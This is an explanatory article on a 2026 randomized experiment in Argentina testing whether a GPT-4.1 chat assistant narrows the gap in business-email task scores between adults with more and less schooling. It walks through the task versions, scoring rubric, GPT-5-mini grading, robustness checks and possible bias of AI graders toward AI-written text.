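# Does generative AI narrow productivity gaps between education groups? The randomized experiment by Cruces and co-authors

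## The question and the study

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. People with very different amounts of schooling now use it for the same kinds of office work, and economists disagree about whether it will narrow or widen the differences in what those people can do. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,174 adults in Argentina, who each had to answer an email from a boss describing a business problem. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work either with an AI chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model or without one.

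The higher-education group had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree, while the lower-education group had a high school diploma and less than half of a postsecondary degree, if any. Among people working without the AI assistant, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher on average (a standard deviation is a unit of spread). Among people who had the assistant, this education gap was 0.139 standard deviations. Both groups did better with AI, but the lower-education group gained more, which closed about three-quarters of the gap.

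### Why schooling is the interesting divide

Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge a person gains through schooling and experience. Human capital raises earnings by making a person more productive, and how much it raises them depends on the tools available. With a spreadsheet, for example, an analyst who knows which questions to ask of the accounts can do a week of sums in an afternoon, while the skills of the clerk who used to do those sums are worth less.

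Skill-biased technological change occurs when a new technology raises the output of educated workers more than that of other workers. Employers then compete for educated workers, and graduates' pay rises relative to other people's unless the supply of graduates keeps up with demand. Cruces and colleagues start from the observation that new technologies have often favored the highly educated and widened gaps in employment and earnings.

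Generative AI could continue the pattern or break it. Answering the boss's email takes several abilities that schooling tends to develop, such as reading a table, reasoning from it to a cause and writing the result up clearly. A chatbot can supply a good deal of this. If it stands in for abilities that some people lack, those people gain most and the gap narrows. But a chatbot also has to be told what to do, and somebody has to notice when its answer is wrong. If those are the abilities that matter, people with more schooling gain most and the gap widens. Both effects can operate at once, so theory alone does not settle the direction. (The economist David Autor has argued for the hopeful possibility, and Daron Acemoglu expects smaller and less equal benefits.)

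The 0.548 and the 0.139 both measure performance, which is different from skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues define skill, following Acemoglu and Autor, as "a worker's endowment of capabilities for performing various tasks." A tool can improve the email that someone sends without adding to that endowment.

### What firms hide

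Much of the research on AI at work before this experiment found that weaker or less experienced workers gained the most. These studies largely covered single firms or occupations, such as management consultants, customer-support agents and software developers. They can show whether AI helps a weak consultant catch up with a strong one, but they are poorly suited to studying differences in schooling because employers have already sorted people through hiring.

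Suppose, for example, that six people in a town apply for a job answering a company's business emails. The three with degrees would score 80, 70 and 45 out of 100, an average of 65. The three without degrees would score 70, 45 and 35, an average of 50. The education gap in the town is therefore 15 points. The company hires everyone who would score at least 70. Its two graduates average 75 and its one employee without a degree scores 70, so the gap inside the company is only 5 points.

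Suppose all six people now get an AI tool that raises any score below 70 to 70 and leaves other scores unchanged. The town's averages become 73.3 and 70, so the gap falls from 15 points to about 3. Nothing changes in the company, because nobody there scored below 70. A researcher who could see only the company would conclude that AI doesn't change the education gap, which is true in the company but not in the town.

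A second problem is that the company may well assign its graduates to write reports for management and the third employee to answer customer queries. We then can't compare them on the same task.

Cruces and colleagues got around both problems by recruiting people outside any firm and giving everyone the same kind of task. They accept that this made the experiment less realistic, because nobody in it had colleagues, a career at stake or a real boss. Studies inside firms include all of these, and they are still the better evidence on what happens once people have been hired. The closest earlier study that Cruces and colleagues cite, published by Haslberger and colleagues in 2025, used a representative sample of working-age people in the UK. In that study, people with more schooling did no better than others without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

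### What random assignment settles

The survey software randomly assigned each participant to work with the assistant (the treatment group) or without it (the control group). If participants had chosen for themselves, motivated and experienced people would probably have chosen the assistant more often, and researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the tool from the advantages those people already had. With enough participants, random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in everything else, such as motivation, typing speed and experience with chatbots. A difference in their average scores would then be due to access to the assistant or to chance.

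The experiment has four averages, one for each combination of schooling and access. Write H for the higher-education average and L for the lower. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap:

(H with AI − L with AI) − (H without AI − L without AI) = 0.139 − 0.548 = −0.409

The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant, but not education. People who get more than halfway through a degree differ from those who don't in many ways besides coursework, including family background, so the 0.548 gap between the two groups cannot be read as the effect of schooling on email-writing. Because access was random, the 0.409 fall in the gap can be read as an estimate of the effect of access, whatever caused the gap in the first place.

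### How big is 0.548?

A standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically lie from their average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. Researchers use it because a raw difference in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary. Half a point is a large difference if nearly everyone scores between 6 and 7, but a small one if scores are spread from 0 to 10.

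Cruces and colleagues measure everyone's scores, including those of people who had the AI assistant, in standard deviations (SD) of the lower-education control group, the people with less schooling who worked without AI. If the scores in that control group had an SD of 2 points (a made-up figure), a gap of 0.548 SD would be about 1.1 points.

In the control group, which worked without AI, participants with more education had a real advantage, but education was a weak basis for guessing which of two people would write the better email. If scores are roughly normal, the average higher-education participant did better than about 71% of the lower-education participants, compared with 50% if there were no gap. If one person is drawn at random from each education group, the one with more education scores higher about 65% of the time, assuming the two groups' scores are equally spread out.

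The same conversion turns the 0.139 into about 56%. This figure is less reliable because it assumes that the assistant left the spread of scores in the lower-education group roughly unchanged. All of these percentages are calculated from the normal curve and are not counts of actual participants.

The "three-quarters" figure is the fall in the gap divided by the gap without AI (0.409 / 0.548, or 75%). Because it is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, but it does require a sizeable gap to start with. It describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that each person with less schooling made up three-quarters of a personal shortfall.

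### The team and its plan

Four of the five economists work in Argentina. Guillermo Cruces is at the Universidad de San Andrés, the national research council CONICET, and the University of Nottingham in England. Diego Fernández Meijide is also at San Andrés, and Ramiro Gálvez and María Lombardi are at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. Sebastian Galiani is at the University of Maryland and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organization in the United States.

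The study received funding from two development bodies, the Inter-American Development Bank (through its research network for Latin America and the Caribbean) and Sur Futuro. *New insights on the future of work in Latin America*, from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), describes Sur Futuro as the regional hub of an initiative called FutureWORKS. The team's acknowledgments list no AI company as a funder.

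The team registered its plan in the American Economic Association's public registry, where researchers can record their plans before they collect data. This is meant to stop a team from measuring twenty things and reporting only the three that worked. *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?* (Cruces, 2025), entry 16607, lists the main outcomes: the score on the task, the time taken, and the score on follow-up questions that everyone would answer without AI. The entry is dated August 28, 2025, a few days before fieldwork began, and the experiment ran from September to November.

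Based on a pilot, Cruces predicted a gap of around 0.7 SD without AI, and gains from the assistant of 0.8 SD for less-educated participants and 0.3 SD for more-educated ones. That implies a gap of about 0.2 SD with AI, so the assistant would close roughly 70% of the gap. In the main experiment, it closed a similar share, although the starting gap was smaller than predicted and both groups gained more. The team calculated that it needed about 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting effects of the predicted size. It said it would recruit more if recruitment went well, and ended up with nearly twice as many.

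The paper mostly matches the registered plan. In the public entry, the team planned to standardize scores against the control group, but the paper uses only the lower-education part of that group. This changes the unit, and therefore the 0.548 and the 0.139, but not the share of the gap closed. The public entry also defines the two groups only by "educational attainment". Cruces and colleagues state that they registered the exact dividing line too, which may be in the part of the trial's record that is closed to the public. The team last updated the entry on February 14, 2026, long after the fieldwork ended, so its current wording is not conclusive evidence of what it contained in August.

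### From February to August 2026

The study first appeared as NBER Working Paper 34851, dated February 16, 2026. Economists commonly circulate working papers years before a journal publishes them. NBER distributes more than 1,200 a year. Its *Working Papers* help page describes them as preliminary results, circulated to encourage discussion and suggestions for revision, which have not had the review that official NBER publications get. Readers can therefore infer something about who wrote a paper from its inclusion in the series, but not that referees have accepted it.

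Torcuato Di Tella's School of Government issued a version in March. The team posted a revised version, dated May 2026, in August on arXiv, an open repository for research papers. Another version is in the discussion-paper series of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists. Lombardi described the findings for general readers in the magazine The Asset on May 7, under the title *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities*. At one point she uses "no postsecondary education" as shorthand for the lower-education group, which also includes people who had started a degree but completed less than half of it.

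The number of participants and the two gap figures are the same in every version, but the interpretation changed. In February Cruces and colleagues wrote that AI narrows the gap by relaxing "cognitive constraints" that limit people with less schooling more. By March they had dropped the word "cognitive". That seems wise, because we can't tell from a higher score on an email whether the assistant relaxed a constraint on reasoning or, say, on spelling.

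The larger change came with the revised abstract, where Cruces and colleagues also ask whether people used the assistant productively or simply delegated the job to it. A gap of 0.139 SD is consistent with either explanation. If every participant had pasted the boss's questions into the chat window and sent back its answers, the gap would have nearly vanished, and the result would have reflected GPT-4.1's ability and shown almost nothing about the participants. Taking the assistant away distinguishes the two explanations, because someone who only pasted should know little about the problem afterward.

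The team concludes that the gains were "not purely driven by delegation." On the follow-up questions, people who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and the lower-education group kept part of its improvement, although a sizable education gap returned. The follow-up questions were planned from the start. The revised abstract also draws on the chat logs and on a comparison between heavy users of the assistant who put in sustained effort of their own and heavy users who did not. The public registration lists neither among its outcomes, so these analyses lack the protection that advance registration gives the main scores.

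## The participants, the task and the assistant

Cruces and colleagues recruited participants through three survey companies, Wonder, Opinaia and Offerwise. Each company keeps a panel of people who have signed up to answer online surveys for payment. Between September and November 2025, the companies emailed invitations to 74,449 panel members whom their records listed as aged 25 to 45 with at least a high school diploma. They told invitees that participation would take about 20 minutes, require a computer and pay the panel's usual amount.

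### From invitation to random assignment

Excluding repeat entries, 3,002 people opened the study's web page, about 4% of those invited. Of these, 557 could not continue because they were using a phone or another device instead of a computer, and another 587 did not agree to take part. Of the remaining 1,858 people, 1,802 filled in a short questionnaire about themselves and 1,795 met the age and schooling requirements. The software then randomly assigned 873 of them to the treatment group and 922 to the control group.

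About a third of the 1,795 participants dropped out, at similar rates in both groups, leaving 1,188 who finished. The researchers excluded 14 submissions: one was copied from someone else's answer, three were from a few days in October when the assistant was out of service, and ten were gibberish. The final sample has 1,174 people, or 1.6% of those invited, with 520 in the lower-education group and 654 in the higher-education group.

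Most of these losses happened before random assignment, so they can't explain a difference between people with and without the assistant. But they limit the result to adults who belong to a survey panel, have access to a computer and are willing to spend 20 minutes on a written business problem. The sample also excludes adults who never finished high school, the group with the least schooling.

Cruces and colleagues report that the computer requirement also kept out slightly more people with less schooling. The remaining lower-education participants are probably more at ease with screens and writing than most Argentines with the same schooling. If so, the education gap without AI is likely to be wider in the general population than in the experiment. But these participants may also have found a chat window easier to use than their peers would, in which case the assistant closed more of the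 gap in the experiment than it would elsewhere. We can't estimate the size of either bias from the data.

Random assignment left one visible imbalance. In the lower-education group, 68% of control participants had only a high school diploma, compared with 60% of treatment participants. The rest had started a degree. This difference in schooling could exaggerate how much the assistant helped, but the distortion is unlikely to be big. Even if having part of a degree raised task scores by half an SD, which is a generous guess, the eight-point difference would raise the treatment average by only 0.04 SD, while the education gap fell by about 0.41 SD. The fall also holds up when Cruces and colleagues adjust for each person's exact level of schooling.

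### Why the line falls at half a degree

In Argentina, people who started college but didn't graduate have had very different amounts of schooling. Public universities and institutes there charge no tuition and admit anyone who has finished high school, so many people enroll and complete only a small part of a program. A 40-year-old who took two courses at 19 and a 26-year-old with one exam left both have an incomplete degree. Studies of technology and inequality often put such people in a middle category of their own, which works poorly in Argentina.

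The researchers therefore split the middle category at the halfway point. Programs at non-university technical and professional institutes also count, because they usually last three years or more.

In the lower-education group, 64% had only a high school diploma and 36% had started a degree. In the higher-education group, 29% had not finished their program, 63% had finished it and 8% also held a graduate degree. These shares imply that about 375 of the 1,174 participants, roughly a third, had an unfinished degree, and the cut-off divides them almost evenly between the two groups. The choice of cut-off could therefore have mattered a great deal. Cruces and colleagues repeated the analysis without these people, and then with all of them in one group or the other, and the results stayed close to the original ones.

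The two groups differ less in education than graduates and non-graduates do, because some people in the lower-education group attended university for a year or two and more than a quarter of the higher-education group has no degree.

### Who took part

The two groups were similar in age and gender, partly because the researchers had tried to balance both within each group. They differed more in their working lives.

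| | Lower-education group | Higher-education group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 520 | 654 |
| Average age | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| Women | 49% | 50% |
| Employees | 63% | 75% |
| Self-employed or employers | 15% | 14% |
| Not working | 22% | 11% |
| Years of work experience | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| Had used AI before | 68% | 77% |

The participants were mostly working people in their thirties. The higher-education group had more work experience on average, even though its members had spent longer studying. Someone with eleven years of office work has probably answered many emails from a boss, so some of that group's advantage on the task may come from work experience rather than education.

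Experience with AI was common in both groups. Two-thirds of the lower-education group had used chatbots before, nine percentage points less than the higher-education group, which therefore had a modest head start. Cruces and colleagues asked about this after the task, and their breakdown covers only the control group, whose members had not just spent ten minutes with an assistant. At the end of the session, they also offered control participants a look at the assistant, and 61% of the lower-education group and 63% of the higher-education group wanted to see it. There is thus little sign that people with less schooling were less curious about it.

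### The pay

Participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about US$18) in supermarket gift cards, on top of the panel's usual payment. The minimum wage at the time was 1,610 pesos an hour, so the top prize was worth more than 15 hours of minimum-wage work. The session took 21 minutes on average.

In the instructions, the researchers asked participants to treat the task as their job and said they would judge the answers as a boss would, on content and presentation. Very good work would earn 25,000 pesos and very poor work nothing. In practice, the researchers ranked people and paid the top third 25,000 pesos, the middle third 12,500 and the bottom third nothing. They ranked each person only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. A lower-education participant without the assistant therefore competed for money with 275 people in the same position, not with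 graduates using GPT-4.1.

This was done for fairness, and it probably didn't affect how hard people tried, because the instructions didn't mention rankings or groups. Participants knew only that better answers paid more. Someone who found the email hard could still have decided the prize was out of reach and given up. The assistant might then have raised effort by making the prize look reachable, as well as helping with the task, and the scores can't be used to separate these two effects.

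### The burger restaurant

Each participant received one of three versions of the task, chosen at random. In the food-delivery version, the participant helps manage a restaurant that sells premium burgers through a delivery app and has two branches, North and South. The boss, Ramiro, writes that customers have been giving the North branch low ratings in recent weeks because their orders arrive late. He asks whether the delivery platform is to blame, whether the North branch gets more orders than the South branch or its orders are growing faster, and whether anything else in the attached report helps explain the delays. He also asks for a suggestion, and he wants evidence for the answers because he plans to share the diagnosis with colleagues.

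The report has a graph of daily orders at each branch over three weeks, a list of average times and a table of staff. The figures in the list and the table are as follows.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an order | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Preparing it | 29 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Delivering it | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Grill staff (average time in the job) | 2 (0.5 months) | 2 (4 months) |
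| Assembly staff | 4 (12 months) | 3 (5 months) |
| Cleaning staff | 6 (15 months) | 7 (7 months) |
| All staff | 12 (11.6 months) | 12 (6 months) |

A burger takes 54 minutes in total to reach a customer of the North branch and 40 minutes to reach a customer of the South branch. Of the 14 extra minutes, 11 come from the kitchen, 2 from the couriers and 1 from accepting the order, so Ramiro should not blame the delivery platform.

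Ramiro's question about orders matters because too many orders could also slow a kitchen. To answer it, participants had to use the graph to compare the two branches' level of orders and how it changed over time. Orders are not the main cause, however, and both explanations that Ramiro himself offers lead away from it. In the public registration, Cruces counts a participant as having found the root cause only if they earn credit for their answer to Ramiro's open question about what else is relevant.

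The cause is the inexperience of the North branch's grill cooks. The staff table shows that its two cooks have been there for two weeks on average, while the South's have been there for four months. This also fits the timing, since the complaints began in recent weeks. The bottom row of the table shows that the North's staff as a whole have nearly twice the experience of the South's, but this is because of its cleaners and assembly workers, who don't cook the burgers.

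A good reply has to combine the times, which show that the kitchen is slow, with the staff table, which suggests that this is because the grill cooks are new. It then proposes something that would help new cooks work faster. For example, Ramiro could swap one grill cook between the branches for a month, so that each kitchen has one experienced person who can train the other. This would cost little, and he could start the next day. Advice to change delivery platforms would be just as concrete, but it would address a difference of only two minutes.

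### The cafeteria and the appliance store

In the other two versions, the boss also describes a problem and suggests explanations, and the participant again has to find the real one in a short report.

In the cafeteria version, a catering business serves lunch at two sites of a company called Infotech. Each site has 125 employees, but those at the North site buy fewer lunches. The boss wonders whether they are eating elsewhere, and whether sales are down in general or only at certain times. Sales are lower at North because administrative staff can work from home on Fridays, sales staff can't, and North has 81 administrative employees while South has 20. A survey rules out competition from other lunch places, since between 75% and 80% of employees at both sites had eaten in the cafeteria on each day of the week.

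If everyone who could stay home on a Friday did so, 44 people would be at the North site and 105 at the South. About 78% of them would eat in the cafeteria, which makes roughly 34 lunches at the North site and 82 at the South. Friday looks normal in the survey because it covered only people who were in the office that day. A sensible manager would cook less at the North site on Fridays, or try to sell its administrative staff more lunches during the rest of the week.

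The appliance version is about an online store in Argentina. Its sales of portable fans usually rise in summer and its sales of portable heaters in winter, but neither rose in 2024. The boss asks whether sales of air conditioners were unusual too, and whether import restrictions could be responsible. The importer delivered fewer air conditioners than the store ordered in 2024 (619 out of 688 in the second half of the year). But it delivered nearly all the fans and heaters, so the shortage doesn't explain why sales of those products didn't rise.

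The store's advertising emails explain the puzzle. In 2023 they promoted fans in the warm months and heaters in the cold ones. In 2024 they promoted portable heaters from January to March, which is summer in Argentina, and fans from April to June, as winter was arriving. Neither product appeared in the emails for the rest of the year. The obvious remedy is to go back to the 2023 calendar.

The task required no knowledge of burgers, catering or heaters, and it was not completely unfamiliar to most people. Only a quarter of lower-education participants in the control group said it was not at all like their job or other things they had done.

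Cruces and colleagues tested the three versions of the task in advance to make sure that lower-education participants would find them challenging but could complete them without AI. That difficulty made a gap without AI more likely, so the 0.548 SD gap is partly a product of the design. It does not measure the typical education gap in office work, which includes many tasks that people with and without degrees do equally well.

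### What the assistant had to work with

Participants in the treatment group saw a chat window on the same page as the task. The survey platform, Qualtrics, could not host a chatbot with the control and record-keeping the researchers wanted, so they built a module that connected the page to GPT-4.1 and stored every message.

The researchers gave the assistant the report before participants began typing, using an opening image and a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and that users normally don't see). In the burger version, these contained the graph, the times, the staff table and a one-sentence summary of the problem. The researchers instructed the assistant to help people interpret the report and to answer all their questions. If someone sent a meaningless message, such as a single period or "bla bla", they told it to ask how it could help and not give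 away the full solution.

The researchers gave the assistant the report, which included the staff table, but not the boss's email. The assistant therefore lacked Ramiro's questions about the platform and the orders, and his request for a suggestion. Participants had to supply these, most simply by copying the whole email into the chat. They saw a reminder on the task page that the assistant had only the report.

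Even a vague request such as "explain the problem" would probably have produced something useful, because the summary already identified the problem as late deliveries from the North branch, and a capable model could look for a cause without further help. But the reply might easily have skipped the question about the delivery platform, which was worth separate points.

### A lesson with a map

Before the task, the treatment group went through a short tutorial that introduced the assistant and suggested ways to use it. Participants could write their own answer and have the assistant correct it, ask specific questions, or paste in the entire instructions and have it solve the task.

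Participants then practiced by writing a short paragraph that named the largest country on a political map of South America and the countries around it. As in the real task, the assistant had the material but not the instructions. The tutorial first had participants type "Solve the task", which produced only a description of the map because the assistant had not been given the question. They then asked the actual question, and finally requested the answer as a short paragraph.

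The tutorial also showed participants how to select the assistant's text with the mouse, copy it and paste it into the answer box. They could use part or all of what the assistant wrote, and the researchers promised that "we will not consider that you are 'copying'". Using the assistant was optional, and pay depended only on the answer.

In the treatment group, 94% of participants sent the assistant at least one message during the tutorial and 77% completed the exercise. Completion rates were almost identical for the lower-education (76%) and higher-education (77%) groups.

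### How the setup could affect the gap

The treatment group thus received a chatbot with a report already loaded into it, a lesson in using the chatbot and permission to copy. The control group received none of these. No group had the chatbot without the lesson or without the preloaded report, so the experiment can't be used to separate the effects of each part. Together, the parts probably narrowed the gap more than a chatbot would if people had to find it and set it up themselves.

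Participants in the experiment did not have to load the report into the assistant or check that it had read the graph correctly. At work, someone who wants help from a chatbot has to do both, and also has to decide which documents matter. People with more schooling would probably do these things better on average, if only because more of them have used AI before.

Leaving out the email had the opposite effect, because users could fail to paste it in. If the email had been loaded too, almost any request could have produced a complete reply, and the two groups' scores would have depended even less on the people in them. The omission kept some role for the user's judgment, but a fairly small one, since pasting in an email is easy once you know you need to.

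The tutorial taught exactly that. It probably helped most where people knew least about chatbots, and those people were somewhat more common in the lower-education group. Evidence from Germany suggests that such knowledge matters. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of 673 final-year IT apprentices access to AI for tasks from their occupation. The gains were generally larger among apprentices with above-average AI literacy. If a few minutes of instruction can bring beginners closer to that level, a tutorial for everyone should narrow the gap. This support is only indirect, because the experiment did not randomize AI literacy, and apprentices with more of it may have been stronger in other ways. People with more schooling may also learn more from the same lesson.

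Permission to copy matters because the finished product was a text. Participants with the assistant could submit its email unchanged, so even a person who writes poorly could hand in clear, well-organized prose. A debater, by contrast, can prepare with a chatbot but has to answer an opponent in person. Roldán-Monés (2026), in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, studied a university debating competition and found that AI helped the stronger students more. Many jobs also lack a clear rule about copying. An employee who suspects that the boss would regard a pasted answer as cheating may use the tool less or spend time disguising the answer. The experiment removed that worry for everyone who had the assistant.

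## How the answers were scored

Cruces and colleagues gave each email in the experiment two marks out of 10, one for content and one for writing.

| | Points |
|---|---|
| **Content** | **10** |
| Answer to the boss's first question | 0–2 |
| Answer to the boss's second question | 0–2 |
| Other relevant evidence from the report | 0–2 |
| Solution | 0–4 |
| **Writing** | **10** |
| Spelling and grammar | 0–2 |
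| Clarity | 0–3 |
| Organization | 0–4 |
| Tone | 0–1 |

In the burger version, the first question is the one about the delivery platform and the second the one about orders, while the inexperienced grill cooks belong under other relevant evidence. Content counts for two-thirds of the overall score and writing for one-third:

Overall score = (2 × content + writing) / 3

An email of under 200 characters that scores zero for content also scores zero for writing, so a single well-spelled sentence can't earn points on its own. Longer emails keep their writing score even if their content is entirely wrong, so a polished email with no correct content could score 3.33 out of 10. This matters because half the participants had a tool that writes polished emails.

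### The solution rule

The four solution points consist of 1 for addressing the root cause, up to 2 for being specific and 1 for being realistic. A participant can propose several actions, and the score depends on the best one that qualifies:

Solution = 0, if no proposed action addresses the root cause

Solution = the highest value of (1 + specificity + realism) among the actions that do address it, otherwise

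Suppose a participant tells Ramiro that the platform is not to blame, compares the number of orders at the two branches but ignores their growth, and points to the North branch's new grill cooks. A grader might give this diagnosis 2, 1 and 2 points. The participant then suggests training the new cooks, without mentioning who would train them or when. The suggestion addresses the root cause (1), is fairly specific (1) and is realistic (1), so the solution gets 3 points and the content gets 8 in total. If the writing earns 7 points, the overall score is (2 × 8 + 7) / 3, or 7.67.

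Suppose someone else sends the same email, with the same diagnosis, but suggests asking the platform for a few more couriers. This is about as specific and realistic as the training, but it doesn't address the slow kitchen. The solution therefore earns 0, content falls to 5, and the overall score falls by two points, to 5.67 out of 10.

Missing the root cause altogether can lower the score by twice as much. The participant loses four content points for the solution and two for other relevant evidence, which together are worth four points overall. An otherwise perfect email would then score 6.

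Bad suggestions do not lower the score. If a participant proposes changing platforms, training the grill cooks and swapping one cook between branches for a month, only the best suggestion that addresses the root cause counts. Someone who has not worked out the cause can list five remedies and still get up to four points if one of them happens to address it. Chatbots readily produce such lists, so the assistant may have raised some solution scores by suggesting more things. A different grader applying the same rule would give these lists the same advantage.

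### Grading by GPT-5-mini

The researchers used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to apply these criteria consistently to a large number of open-ended answers. They had announced in the public registration that they would grade with a language model and check 10% of the answers by hand.

During the pilot, Cruces and co-authors wrote a detailed rubric for each of the three versions of the task. Each rubric contains the boss's email, the report, the criteria and short sample answers that illustrate each score, so that the model can compare an answer with, say, a one-point example. In standing instructions, written in Spanish, they told the model to grade extremely rigorously, infer nothing a participant left out and give zero for missing content.

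GPT-5-mini graded one email at a time. It received only the email and the rubric, with no label showing the participant's schooling or whether they had access to the assistant. It returned a score for each item, including a separate score for every action the participant had proposed. The researchers told it not to choose the best action. Ordinary code did that, then applied the 200-character rule and added up the points. The model could therefore misjudge an email, but it couldn't add the points incorrectly or fail to apply the solution rule.

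A language model can score the same text differently each time, so the researchers had it grade every email ten times and used the average. For 83% of emails, the highest and lowest scores were less than 1.5 points apart. The spread was larger for the rest, so a single score would have been an unreliable measure of one person's email. But these errors largely cancel out across a group. Correlations between the grading runs ranged from 0.981 to 0.986 (1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship). The estimated effects of the assistant were also almost identical in every run.

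GPT-5-mini also graded the open-ended follow-up question on a scale from 0 to 2, and the team marked the two multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The open-ended question counts for half of the follow-up score, and each multiple-choice question counts for a quarter.

### Other graders

Ten runs of one model can agree and still all be wrong, so Cruces and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of two human graders and three AI grading methods designed by an outside researcher, Santiago Afonso. The rank correlation in the table measures only how closely two methods agree on the order of the emails.

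| Compared with the main score | Emails | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two human graders | 117 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| Human grader 1 | 117 | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| Human grader 2 | 117 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Afonso, AI-written rubric | 1,145 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Afonso, same rubric with fact sheets | 1,145 | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Afonso, Elo ratings | 1,145 | 0.784 | 0.934 |

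Two economics students at the Universidad de San Andrés graded a random sample of emails using the same detailed rubrics as GPT-5-mini. The team balanced the sample by task version, education, access to AI and whether the AI score was above or below the median. The students did not know that the experiment compared education groups or that some participants had an AI assistant. The team told them not to be suspicious of very good answers or mark them down for looking AI-written. This instruction fits the experiment's rules, which allowed copying, but it means that the students' scores don't show how a skeptical boss would react to such an email.

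Afonso worked from the registered scoring scheme and the task materials, without seeing the team's detailed rubrics or knowing which group anyone was in. For his first method, he had OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Pro turn the scheme into a full rubric, which another version of GPT-5.1 then applied. This grader had to work out from the graph and tables what was wrong at the restaurant each time it graded an email. Afonso's second method spared it that work with fact sheets that listed the root cause, the other key facts and common misreadings. The results barely changed. (The 29 emails missing from his comparisons are ones that the team forgot to send him.)

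The researchers also had two models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.0, grade all the answers once. The estimated gains from using the assistant were somewhat larger for both education groups with Haiku's scores than in the main results, and somewhat smaller with Gemini's. The difference between the two groups' gains was close to the main estimate with either model's scores.

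### Ratings from a tournament

Afonso's third method used rankings instead of points. An AI model ranked ten emails about the same version of the task from best to worst, with no ties. Afonso treated the ranking as nine matches, in which each email beat the one directly below it.

He then calculated Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to estimate strength from wins and losses. Every email starts with a rating of 1000. Before each match, the two ratings imply a chance that email *i* will beat email *j*:

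P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of *j* − rating of *i*) / 400))

If *i* wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − P) and *j*'s falls by the same amount. When two emails rated 1000 are compared, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. If the winner then beats an email rated 1100, it gains about 20 points rather than 16, because it had only a 38% chance of winning.

Under this system, one ranking of ten emails reveals little about the middle of the order, because the emails in second and ninth place each have one win and one loss. Repeated rankings sort out the middle by placing each email in new groups with new neighbors. Each email took part in about 20 matches, which works out to roughly eleven groups.

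The Elo ratings put the emails in nearly the same order as the main scores, with a rank correlation of 0.934. The ordinary correlation is lower, at 0.784, because the two methods space the emails differently. Scores must fall between 0 and 10 but ratings have no limits, so the very best and very worst emails are further from the rest in the ratings. The gap between the education groups still narrowed significantly when the researchers used the ratings, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the points scheme.

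### Do AI graders favor AI writing?

All the checks with AI graders are open to the same objection. Many participants with the assistant submitted text that GPT-4.1 had written, and a language model then graded it. If language models score text written by language models too highly, some of the assistant's measured benefit could come from that bias.

Research suggests that AI graders may favor AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between items, such as products, that came with either a human-written or an AI-written description, and they chose the AI-described items more often than people did. In the study's first version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), GPT-4 picked the product with a GPT-4 description about 88% of the time, compared with 28% for human judges. Choosing a product from its description differs from marking an email against a rubric,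 and these models are now old. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar finding for essay scoring, where AI graders tended to rate GPT's text above human writing.

A detailed rubric helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as graders and found that many favored their own answers even where a computer program could verify each criterion. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of models. It gave no bonus to gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, which is mildly reassuring because in the experiment GPT-5-mini graded a related model's text, not its own. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy. If the same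 holds for business emails, the writing mark is more likely to be biased than the content mark.

*Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* compared AI and human ratings of several chatbots' answers about heart disease and found no statistically significant tendency for AI graders to favor their own company's chatbot. The AI graders generally gave higher ratings than people did. All the answers came from AI, so the comparison can't show whether the graders would have preferred AI answers to human ones.

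Running GPT-5-mini ten times doesn't address the objection, because the same preference would appear in every run. Afonso's first two methods don't help much either, since they also used OpenAI models. His Elo ratings may be the most vulnerable to this bias, even though they look like the most independent check. Pombal and colleagues found that models favored their own text considerably more when they compared two answers directly than when they marked answers against a rubric.

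Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are a better test of whether GPT-5-mini favored OpenAI's writing in particular, but they can't rule out a bias toward AI prose that models from different companies share. In *AI AI Bias*, Meta's and Mistral's models also strongly preferred products when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. Similarly, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 had an 8.1% bias toward mathematical proofs from OpenAI's models.

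The two students gave the only marks in the study that don't come from an AI. Their marks have a correlation of 0.951 with GPT-5-mini's, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward AI text, because such a bias can leave the correlation almost unchanged. For example, suppose human graders give the control group an average of 5 and the treatment group an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each. If an AI grader agreed with them perfectly except for adding a full point to every email in the treatment group, the correlation would still be 0.99. In *Proof or Bluff?*, OpenAI's o4-mini matched human graders more closely than the other AI graders did, and it still clearly favored answers from OpenAI's models.

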